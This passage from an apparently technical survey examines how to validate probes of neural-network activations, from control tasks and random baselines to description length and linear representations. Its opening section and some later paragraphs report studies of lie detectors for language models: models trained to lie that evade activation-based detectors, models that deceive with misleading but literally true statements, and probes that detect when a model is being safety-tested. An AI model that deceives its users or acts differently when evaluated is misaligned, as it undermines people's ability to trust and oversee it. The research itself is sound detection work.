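Researchers have since extended probes for lying and deception from isolated statements to conversations, where new correlations arise. Chat models learn to be honest and to follow instructions, so their truthful answers usually also follow instructions.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on Llama 3.3 70B. They had the model answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. If each answer follows the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) that produced it, the prompt alone reveals which answers are false. The researchers therefore also placed the true and false answers after the same character's prompt. In a separate test of obedience, they asked for a sum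 such as 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared the answers "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives the AUROC for four of the earlier probes and for a new one, where 0.5 is chance and 0 means that the probe ranked every false answer above every true one.

| Data that trained the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
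| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe: true and false statements, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes in the table rated "[11]" as more truthful than "(13)" almost every time. Two also fell below chance once the prompt no longer revealed the label. Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe partly on questions whose instructions demanded the wrong answer. Obedience therefore could not predict the training labels, so the probe's perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising. Its success with the characters is better evidence, because none of them appeared in its training data.

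Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that they have probably not found every confounder. In Gemma 4, a newer model, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the obedience test and on two similar tests, which set truth against likely wording and against a character's private beliefs. But it scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

Prompting a model to lie may make its lies unusually easy to detect. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 31 models and found that prompted lies were easier to detect in more capable models. But every detector that used activations did much worse on 13 models that had learned to lie in training. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false, so even a perfect truth probe would miss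 some deception.

### Properties that the task does not need

A probe can also correctly detect a property in a network's activations and still mislead researchers about why the property is there. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For one version of the task, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help. They then trained probes to tell past-tense sentences from present-tense ones. For one type of network, the probe scored 82.8% when the network had been trained only on past-tense pairs and 82.9% when it had been trained on an ordinary sample of the same size.

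Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, a comparable probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. This was still above chance, and accuracy was again almost the same whether or not the training data had varied in tense.

They also built an artificial task to control which information the network needed. The network was given pairs of strings made of the letters a and b and had to classify whether both began with the same letter. They then inserted the letter c into a random half of the strings. The c was unrelated to the answer, but a probe could detect its presence from the network's representation with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information, while larger probes did not necessarily extract more. A network with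 spare capacity may therefore keep details of its input that its training never rewarded.

The results count against the common inference that a network must have learned tense because its task requires it, but they do not show that the networks ignored tense.

### Changing the input without retraining the probe

The most direct remedy is to change the named property while keeping its suspected correlates fixed, or the other way round, and apply the same probe again. Bhardwaj and colleagues build this test into their definitions. They call a property weakly decodable if a linear probe predicts it on new data from the training distribution, and strongly decodable if the same probe remains accurate when the researcher changes the inputs on which the property depends. Retraining would undermine the test because the new probe could find a new shortcut.

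Their robot probe failed this test because its output barely depended on which fruit the instruction named. They then trained another probe, at a later layer, on data that included swapped instructions, all labelled "no progress yet". This probe's output did depend on the instruction, but R² on ordinary data fell from 0.95 to 0.33. Since every swapped instruction had the same label, the new probe could also have learned to detect a mismatch between instruction and scene.

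When researchers cannot hold a correlate fixed, they look for a new domain in which the correlation breaks. Changing the topic is often not enough. The probes that Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt passed on new topics but failed on negation. Marks and Tegmark's probes for likely text were accurate on Spanish translations, where likelihood and truth had a correlation of 0.95, but worse than chance on datasets where unlikely statements tended to be true. A transfer test therefore rules out only the correlates that do not track truth in the new data. Common belief matches truth in geography, chemistry and translation, so a probe for common belief would pass all three. Test data that can detect such a probe must include popular falsehoods and obscure truths.

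### Comparing the probe with a classifier that sees only the surface

Another remedy is to measure how well a classifier performs using only the surface features of the text. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) develops such a method to test whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. A probe learns to distinguish the suspect questions from reference questions that the model has supposedly never seen. If the reference questions are newer, they also differ in topic and vocabulary. Braun cites a study by Das and colleagues in which a classifier with no access to the model separated such sets well.

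Braun's control is a classifier of the same type as the probe, given only properties that the model under test did not compute. These properties include the average of the word vectors before any layer has processed them, short sequences of characters, length, punctuation, and the probabilities that an unrelated model gives the text. The excess separability at a layer is the probe's accuracy minus the control's.

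The plain difference between the probe's score and the control's was unusable. With limited data, a control with more features is harder to fit and scores lower, which makes the difference larger. Braun simulated cases in which the model had seen none of the questions, so any detection was a false alarm. A test using the largest difference across layers should have raised false alarms in 5% of runs. It raised them in 3% of runs when the control had 96 features and in 99% when it had 1,200.

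Braun therefore compares layers with one another. If A_ℓ is the probe's accuracy at layer ℓ, A₀ is the control's accuracy, and the weights w_ℓ add up to zero, then

Σ w_ℓ (A_ℓ − A₀) = Σ w_ℓ A_ℓ

and the control's accuracy cancels out. The test now asks whether accuracy rises across the layers in the way that memorisation should produce. But surface differences can also become easier to read in later layers, and in one simulation this caused false alarms in 72% of runs. As a correction, Braun splits part of the reference set into two groups that differ on the surface, measures how well a probe separates them at each layer, and subtracts the result. In the same simulation, this brought false alarms back to 5%.

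The correction was too noisy on real models, where its estimate varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the test statistic did under random relabelling. Accounting for this variation raised the p-value of Braun's only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The method also detected nothing in models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the benchmark questions, so it cannot yet confirm even a known case.

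A surface control for the truth probe would show whether length, topic or phrasing could explain the 95%. It would not rule out that the probe reads common belief instead of truth, because a classifier given only the wording of "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" has no information about what people believe about Denver.

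## Control tasks and random baselines

A probe's score depends on the activations, the labels and the probe itself. A surface control replaces the activations with plain properties of the text. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) instead replaced the labels with random ones, which the network could not have learned beforehand, to measure how much a probe can memorise by itself.

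### A random label for every word

The main task was part-of-speech tagging, which assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun". The network was ELMo, an early language model whose vector for a word depends on the whole sentence.

Hewitt and Liang built the control task by giving each word type (each distinct word in the vocabulary) a random tag, drawn according to the tags' real frequencies. A word type keeps its tag in every context, so if "run" gets the tag "adjective", every "run" in the training and test sentences counts as an adjective. They then trained a new probe of the same design to predict the random tags from the same activations. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

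A probe can learn the control task by identifying the word from its activation and memorising the word's tag. Its highest expected accuracy is the share of test words that also occur in the training sentences, plus the share of the remaining words it would get right by chance. If every occurrence of a word had received its own random tag, no probe could have beaten chance on new sentences, and the control could not have measured memorisation.

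The table gives the results for ELMo's first layer, in percent.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on the real part-of-speech tags. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units can learn nearly any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Even the linear probe memorises a lot. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduces accuracy on the real task but makes memorising much harder.

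Dropout, at the time the most popular way to restrain probes, did not raise selectivity. It randomly sets some of a probe's inputs and hidden values to zero during training, which is meant to stop the probe from learning patterns that hold only in the training data. It probably did not help here because each word has the same random tag in the test sentences, so memorised tags are still correct there. Penalising large weights or training on fewer sentences raised selectivity, but only at some settings.

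The second task was to find the word on which each word depends grammatically, such as the verb for its subject. For the control, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words by multiplying their activations with a weight matrix, reached 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, a selectivity of 6.6. (The paper's text gives 16.7, but its results table lists that figure for the bilinear probe with dropout.) A probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so it learned the random rules slightly better than the grammar. Hewitt and Liang still consider such a probe reasonable for this task if researchers tune it for selectivity, because ELMo may store some of the grammar in a form that a bilinear probe cannot read.

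A control task for the truth probe could assign each city a random label and use it for every statement about that city. If a probe learned these labels nearly as well as the real ones, the truth probe's 95% accuracy might come from memorising facts about the cities in the training statements.

### Comparing layers

A linear probe predicts parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but its selectivity is higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer because it is closer to the input, so the probe may be guessing the tag from the word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post about the paper, says the result reopens the question of which layer represents parts of speech better but doesn't settle it.

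This caution is right, because the second layer's advantage comes entirely from the control task. Accuracy on the real tags fell by 0.6 points between the layers, while accuracy on the random tags fell by 6.0. A layer can therefore gain selectivity just by making words harder to identify. The reversal also did not occur with the bilinear probe on the grammar task, where the first layer had higher accuracy and slightly higher selectivity.

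### Disputes about selectivity

A probe's accuracy on a control task depends partly on the network being probed, although the task is meant to measure the probe alone. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran the same control task on the language model GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. A probe with hidden layers predicted the random tags with 69.6% accuracy on the trained network and 45.7% on the random one. Selectivity therefore also depends on how easily the probe can identify words in the activations.

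Li and colleagues also tried a method without a separate probe. They trained a set of vectors to place before the input so that GPT-2 itself would output the tag. This method had the lowest selectivity of the three they compared, at 19.8 points against 24.4 for the probe with hidden layers and 40.8 for a linear one. But judged by the random network, it learned the least by itself. It reached only 13.1% on the real tags there, barely more than the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, while the probe with hidden layers reached 47.9%.

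*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects to the purpose of control tasks. A control task gives each word only one tag, whereas real words can be ambiguous ("love" can be a noun or a verb). The best possible solution to a control task is therefore a lookup table with no trained parameters, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing those that are bad at memorising. The paper questions why researchers should penalise memorisation, since knowing a language includes having memorised its words. It also calls the choice between "the representation encodes the structure" and "the probe learned the task" a false dichotomy, because a probe can learn a task only from information that the activations contain.

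The paper's alternative is a control function, which changes the activations and keeps the real labels. For example, it replaces each vector that depends on the sentence with one that depends only on the word. The gain is the difference in information about the label Z:

G = I(Z; h) − I(Z; c(h))

where c(h) is the altered activation. In the experiments that compared BERT with fastText, the estimated gain for parts of speech was positive in only five of eleven languages, so most of the information needed for tagging was already available from the word alone.

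Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction between the representation and the probe. They write a probe's expected loss as

loss = H(Z) − I(Z; h) + KL

where KL measures how far the probe's predictions are from the best predictions that the activations allow. The loss can be low because the activations are informative or because the probe has learned to use them well. Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent. Their derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the activations. But each control label depends on the word, and an activation normally reveals its word, as the experiment with the random GPT-2 also suggests.

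Without that assumption, selectivity can be interpreted more simply as relative ease of learning. If the activations fully determine both the real and the random labels, then H(Z) and I(Z; h) cancel on each task, and the difference between the two losses is the difference between the two KL terms. Selectivity then compares how well the probe learned two tasks for which the information was equally available.

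Zhu and Rudzicz also compared the two criteria on more than 10,000 probe settings in three languages and found rank correlations between 0.09 and 0.16. They describe this as high agreement because the accuracy and loss versions of a single criterion correlated about as weakly. All of these correlations are low, so the choice of criterion can change which probe looks best. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes description length as a measure that does not require tuning probes for selectivity.

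A highly selective probe can still compute the property itself instead of reading it from the layer. Ten hidden units are too few to memorise the tags of thousands of words, but two are enough to compute the XOR of two features that the layer represents separately. Hewitt and Liang's large probe often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, and they suspected that it had combined separate signals for plurals and for proper nouns.

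Selectivity cannot show whether a probe reads the intended property or one correlated with it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) considers truth probes trained only in situations where the model is expected to answer truthfully. In these situations, the true answer is also the answer the task prescribes, so a probe for one is the same as a probe for the other and has the same selectivity. On tasks that call for deception, the two interpretations of the probe predict opposite results.

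### Networks that never learned anything

Another control keeps the probe and the real labels but replaces the network with an untrained copy. The difference between the probe's scores on the two networks estimates what training added. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, applied this baseline to LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time. They trained part-of-speech probes on 100%, 10% and 1% of their labelled sentences. The table compares the probes' accuracy, in percent, with that of a rule that gives each word its most common tag in the training data.

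| Labelled data for the probe | Trained language model | Untrained network | Commonest tag for each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96.9 | 93.7 | 89.9 |
| 10% | 96.1 | 90.5 | 88.6 |
| 1% | 94.8 | 74.5 | 81.8 |

With all the data, an untrained network came within about three points of the trained one and even beat every autoencoder in the study (networks trained to reproduce their input). With 1% of the data, it did worse than the simple rule.

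To explain this, Zhang and Bowman tested whether a probe could identify neighbouring words from an activation. The probe did better on untrained networks than on any trained one. Random weights mix the words of a sentence together but leave them recoverable, so a probe with enough examples can memorise which tags go with which combinations of words. Trained networks lose some of this detail but arrange words by grammatical role, which a probe can learn from few examples. The blog post on control tasks makes a similar point about any representation that preserves the whole sentence, comparing it to a camera whose photographs can be used to train a classifier, which doesn't mean that the camera has learned to classify images.

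The baseline is higher when the label takes fewer steps to compute from the input. *Inside the Loop* (2026) studied networks that follow a chain of links through a permutation, and trained probes to read the position after each step. On an untrained network, these probes scored within 0.008 of chance.

Judging whether a statement about a city is true requires knowledge that the statement does not contain, so an untrained network should be of little help to a truth probe unless the same cities appear in the probe's training and test statements.

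Random networks also differ from one another. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) compared models pretrained on recordings of brain activity with untrained copies. The untrained copy did at least as well for three of six models on sleep stages and three on emotions. But two random copies of the same model differed by 0.030 on average, and in one case scored 0.857 and 0.741. Many of the differences between trained and untrained models were no larger than this. Cutting the labels to 10% did not reveal an advantage for the trained models, unlike in Zhang and Bowman's experiments.

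"Untrained" can also mean different things. Hewitt and Liang's baseline was only partly untrained, because it put random layers on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.1% accuracy on this baseline and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer.

### Permutation tests

A researcher can make many random draws rather than one and count how often a draw scores at least as well as the real result. A permutation test does this by shuffling the labels.

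Suppose a researcher has fixed a direction in advance and uses it to read eight new statements. The four true statements get readings of 9, 8, 7 and 5, which add up to 29, and the four false ones get 6, 4, 3 and 2. If the direction had nothing to do with truth, any four of the eight statements would have been equally likely to be the true ones. Of the 70 ways to choose four statements from eight, only two give a sum of at least 29: the actual one, and 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 = 30. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this good by chance, is 2/70, or about 0.029.

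With 400 test statements, there are far too many arrangements to list, so researchers draw B random ones and calculate

p = (1 + number of random draws that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If the researcher trained the probe on the data, each draw must also shuffle the training labels and train a new probe. The same formula works with untrained networks in place of shuffled labels. Suppose the truth probe scores 95%, and the researcher trains the same kind of probe on each of 19 untrained networks. If none of these probes reaches 95%, p is 1/20, or 0.05. If three do, p is 4/20, or 0.20, and the score is not good evidence that the network learned anything about truth in training.

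Each kind of random baseline tests a different explanation, and researchers sometimes conclude too much from one. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes a probe that predicted the final answers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to multiple-choice questions with 88.0% accuracy. The same probe trained on random labels reached 28.2%, and the paper concludes that the real probe reads out information rather than computing the answer itself. This does not follow, because the random labels had no connection to the questions. Even a probe that could solve the questions itself would have failed to predict the answers after training on such labels.

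*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares probes that detect safety tests with random directions. The random directions stayed near chance, so the probes did not succeed merely because almost any direction would separate tests from ordinary conversations, which was the worry about the sleeper-agent probe. But the tests and conversations came from different datasets, and a probe that picked up some other difference between the datasets would also beat random directions. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used several controls. Its probes consistently beat the shuffled-label control, but in some models and layers they did not beat a classifier given only the words of the text.

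### The dead salmon

A p-value of 0.029 looks convincing if the researcher chose one direction in advance. If the researcher had tried one direction at each of 32 layers, chance alone would produce about one result this good on average, since 32 × 0.029 is about 0.9.

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) demonstrated this problem in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* by scanning a dead salmon while they showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They tested each of 8,064 small volumes, called voxels, for a difference in signal between the photographs and rest. At a threshold of p < 0.001, about eight voxels would pass by chance. Sixteen passed, some of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. No voxels passed after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

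The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For a 5% chance of any false alarm across 32 layers, each layer must reach p < 0.0016, which takes at least 639 random draws. This is stricter than necessary because neighbouring layers resemble one another. A researcher can instead record the best score across layers for each random draw and compare the real best score with those.

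Correcting for multiple tests does not help if a researcher uses the same data to choose a result and to report its size. Bennett and colleagues treat this as a separate error in the journal version of the study. For example, a researcher might choose the layer with the highest test accuracy and then report that accuracy. The remedy is to choose the layer on other data. According to *Go Figure*, a paper on images in neuroscience, people often cite the salmon as proof that brain scans are unreliable, although the study's message was only that researchers should correct for multiple tests.

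*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to neural networks. In a BERT model with random weights, an uncorrected search using 300 film reviews found many directions that correlated with whether a review was positive. According to the paper, correction should remove these correlations. The harder cases are probes that clearly beat chance but do not clearly beat probes on random networks. On the trained BERT, sentiment probes beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 randomised copies at any layer. Part-of-speech probes passed the test only at the middle layers. The paper notes that the other layers still contain information about parts of speech, much of which comes directly from the input words.

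A third experiment used Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Adding random layers on top of them lowered this to about 0.38, while the trained network's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones. Training therefore made location easier to read, although the word vectors already contained much of the geography.

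According to the paper, sparse autoencoders and methods that match networks to algorithms can also produce plausible explanations of random networks. The paper calls passing a test against such networks "a low bar", because several incompatible explanations may still fit the trained network equally well.

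## Simplicity as a constraint

If a network already represents whether a statement is true, a probe should need fewer parameters or training examples than if it had to work out the answer itself. Many researchers therefore judge a readout by how simple its probe is and how little training data it needs, as well as by its accuracy. The most common approach is to allow only linear probes, but researchers can also measure how many parameters or examples a probe needs.

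### Counting the bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, by Elena Voita and Ivan Titov, measures how many bits it takes to transmit labels with the help of a probe. For example, a sender who has the activations of 1,000 statements and their true-or-false labels might want to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has only the activations. Without the activations, each label takes one bit. If both parties have a probe that gives the correct label a probability of p, a standard code can transmit that label in −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and about 0.15 bits for p = 0.9. The total is the probe's cross-entropy loss, so the labels take fewer bits when the probe predicts them better.

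The receiver doesn't have the probe, however, so the bits needed to describe it count too. Sending the truth probe's 4,097 weights directly, at 16 bits each, would take about 66,000 bits, far more than sending the labels themselves.

The online code avoids sending any weights. The two parties agree in advance on the type of probe, its starting weights and the training method. The sender transmits a first block of labels without a probe. Both parties then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses it to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until all the labels have arrived. If the blocks end at labels t₁, t₂ and so on, and there are K possible labels, the description length is

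L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels.

Suppose the first 100 truth labels take 1 bit each to encode, the next 400 take 0.4 bits each, and the last 500 take 0.2 bits each. The total is 100 + 160 + 100 = 360 bits, compared with 1,000 without the activations. A probe that ended up equally good but learned more slowly, needing 0.9 bits per label in the second block, would take 560 bits. If the labels came from coin tosses, no probe would average below 1,000 bits.

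Voita and Titov estimate the number of bits needed to describe the probe itself by subtracting the loss of a probe trained on all the labels from the total. If that loss were 0.15 bits per label in the example, the labels would account for 150 of the 360 bits and the probe for the other 210.

Their second method, the variational code, does send the weights, but only as precisely as the predictions require. Weights that could vary a lot without harming the predictions take few bits to send. The method also removes hidden units that the probe does not need.

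### Real and random tags

Voita and Titov applied both codes to the part-of-speech control task, which gives each word type a random tag. Their probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The table shows its accuracy in percent and the length of the online code in thousands of bits. A code that treats all 45 tags as equally likely would take about 5,100 thousand bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
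|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe predicted the random tags, which never depend on the sentence, more accurately than the real ones. But the random tags took far more bits to encode, because the probe had to learn thousands of unrelated assignments. Across ten probe designs on this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. On layer 1, the variational code cut the probe's two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

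Description length is thus less sensitive than accuracy to the choice of probe, but it still has to be compared with a baseline. Even the random tags compressed to between a seventh and a seventeenth of the 5,100, so a short code does not by itself show that the network learned the property. Compression also depends on the amount of data. Learning a fixed rule adds a limited amount to the code length, while the rule shortens the code for every further label, so with enough labels even a complicated rule reduces the total.

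The two codes mostly agreed. Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy that had random layers above the trained word vectors. The codes disagreed on layer 2 for coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The online code was shorter for the trained network (55 against 65 thousand bits), but the variational code was slightly shorter for the random one (54.3 against 56.8 thousand bits).

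### Information that a limited reader can use

Mutual information cannot distinguish the layers of an injective network, because every layer contains all the information in the input. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace it with the information that a limited reader can use. Let V be the set of predictors available to the reader, such as all linear probes. For a label Z and an activation h, they define

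H_V(Z | h) = the lowest expected loss that any predictor in V can achieve from h

I_V(h → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | h)

where H_V(Z) is the lowest expected loss without the activation. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors of a number, with normally distributed errors of fixed size, it equals R² times the variance of that number.

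Processing can add usable information even though it can never add mutual information. In an example from Xu and colleagues, decrypting a message adds usable information for a reader without the key. A layer may do something similar when it turns the names of a city and a country into a direction that represents truth.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extend the definition to measure what an activation adds to a baseline B, such as the word's context-free vector. They train one probe on B and the activation joined into a single long vector, and another on B joined to a vector of zeros. The difference in loss estimates

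I_V(h → Z | B) = H_V(Z | B) − H_V(Z | B, h)

Subtracting the scores of two separate probes, one on h and one on B, can mislead. For example, a layer might encode the part of speech only for words whose tag depends on the sentence. Since most words are unambiguous, a probe on this layer (h) would do worse than one on the word vectors (B), and the layer would appear to contribute nothing. Conditional probing would detect the layer's contribution, because its probe reads h and B together and could take the other tags from B.

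Separate probes measured 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech beyond the word vectors in ELMo's first layer, and 0.16 in its second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. This largely settles the question Hewitt and Liang left open about the two layers. The first is still ahead, but about half of its lead came from information that the word vectors already contained. In RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, part-of-speech information missing from the word vectors also lasted into deeper layers than separate probes had suggested. For names and sentiment, conditioning did not change the pattern across layers.

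For the truth probe, B could contain the length, topic and phrasing of each statement. If the joint probe clearly outperforms the probe on B alone, the activations contribute information that these features do not. But usable information doesn't measure how many examples a probe needs, so it doesn't replace description length.

### Plotting accuracy against complexity

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) train many probes on each representation and plot their accuracy against their complexity. They keep each probe for which no other is both simpler and more accurate. These probes form a curve, and the area under it summarises the accuracy that probes can reach on that representation across a fixed range of complexity.

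They measured the complexity of linear probes by the rank of the weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions the probe reads. They also used the nuclear norm, a related measure that takes the size of the weights into account. For probes with hidden layers, they shuffled the labels and measured how many the probe could memorise.

The results show the problem with valuing simplicity alone. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, linear probes on "one-hot" vectors, which only identify the word, predicted parts of speech better than probes on BERT at every level of complexity, measured by the nuclear norm of the probe's matrix. Since a word's identity usually determines its tag, the simplest successful probe just uses that identity. The comparison may have favored the one-hot vectors, because training adjusted them together with the probe, while the penalty applied only to the probe's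 matrix.

Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy and tried a harder one, in which the probe had to reconstruct the grammatical structure of the whole sentence. In English, the area under the curve was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. But in Marathi, BERT scored 0.25, slightly below fastText at 0.27.

### Why simple should mean linear

A transformer's own components begin by reading activations through linear maps. An attention head multiplies the activations by a matrix before moving information between positions, and another matrix turns the final activation into a score for each possible next token. These components can read a property in a single step if it is encoded along a direction.

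In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) turn this observation into a theorem about properties that some weighted sum w·h can decode in every context. Two contexts that share a value of the property must give the same w·h, so their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The relevant part of the activation therefore lies in the same subspace in every context. For example, the component for "France" must be the same whether the text mentions Paris or Marseille.

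The argument assumes that a linear map can decode the property. It doesn't show that a network has to store everything it uses in that form, and one of the paper's experiments suggests that it doesn't. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 (arithmetic with remainders) and replaced its final linear map with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In other runs, where the model arranged the numbers in a circle, linear probes worked too.

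Standard transformers contain a nonlinear block of this kind in every layer, so the same could happen in their middle layers. Saurez and colleagues accept a similar exception for the step where attention selects which positions to read from. The architecture makes linear codes convenient but doesn't require the network to use them.

### Evidence for linear representations

The linear representation hypothesis has a strong version, in which networks represent all features as directions, and a weak version, in which they represent some features this way. Lee and colleagues' survey lists a great deal of support for the weak version. Researchers have found directions for the sentiment of film reviews, political perspective, and the latitude and longitude of places. Templeton and colleagues found one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, and strengthening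 it made the model write about the bridge. But the weak version is almost impossible to refute, because finding a feature that is not represented as a direction does not contradict it.

Linear structure also depends on what a model saw in training. Merullo and colleagues found in 2025 that a linear map could get from a model's representation of a country to its capital, but not from a company to its chief executive. The difference seems to depend on how often the two names appear together in the training data. According to Lee and colleagues, earlier work observed the same contrast in models that had learned both relations well, so a linear method can miss a relation the model has learned.

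Existing theory also does not explain why experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. The main proofs apply to the last layer, where a linear map turns activations into token scores.

### Circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. They call a feature like this irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that are independent or never active together. To test whether models use the circles, they took prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's position on the circle, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

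A circle lies in a plane, so two linear probes can read it, one for each coordinate. In this sense the code is still linear. A single yes-or-no probe is more limited. If the activations varied only in this plane, the probe's boundary would be a straight line, which could separate the weekend from the other days, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest. By Cover's formula, the probe could produce only 44 of the 128 ways to label seven days.

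The shape of the circle can also suggest content that is not there. Engels and colleagues observed that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B in *Spokes, not a Ring*. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, about as far as phrases such as "very rainy" did, whereas neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. When a sentence left the day uncertain, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle rather than towards the other day. A probe that mapped every angle to a time of the week would therefore give precise but spurious readings between the days.

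The model may not calculate with the circle either. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) report in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, then converting 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. The sum was present by layer 18, but probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. This is compatible with the results of Engels and colleagues, since the circle may store the starting day or month while the addition uses another format.

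### Codes based on magnitude

Some codes do not fit into separate linear subspaces. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to read up to nine symbols, one at a time, and then repeat them. The smallest networks stored all the symbols in the same directions, each at a scale set by its position in the sequence. Decimal digits work similarly. To isolate the 3 in 0.73, one first has to identify the 7 and subtract 0.7.

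Csordás and colleagues tried to replace individual symbols in each network's final activation to find out how the network stored them. The table shows how often the network gave the intended output after an intervention.

| Coordinates in the activation | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear subspace per symbol | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| One linear subspace per pair of neighbouring symbols | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
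| One scale per position | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The network with 48 coordinates repeated 95% of sequences correctly, but a researcher using only linear methods would have found almost nothing in it. In the two largest networks, interventions on linear subspaces and on scales both worked, so a successful intervention did not identify a unique code. The smallest networks may have used scales because they lacked room for separate subspaces. These results refute the strong version of the hypothesis, but provide little evidence about how often large language models use scale-based codes.

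### Cheap probes for the wrong property

The number of bits needed to describe a probe depends on which probes the researcher counts as simple. In a code that sends the weights, describing a probe takes −log₂ q bits, where q is the prior probability the sender and receiver gave it. If they gave one probe half of the total probability, describing it would take a single bit, however complicated it was. Pimentel and colleagues raise the same objection when they warn that researchers can "hack" the prior. The online code has no explicit prior over weights, but its length still depends on the probe's design and training method.

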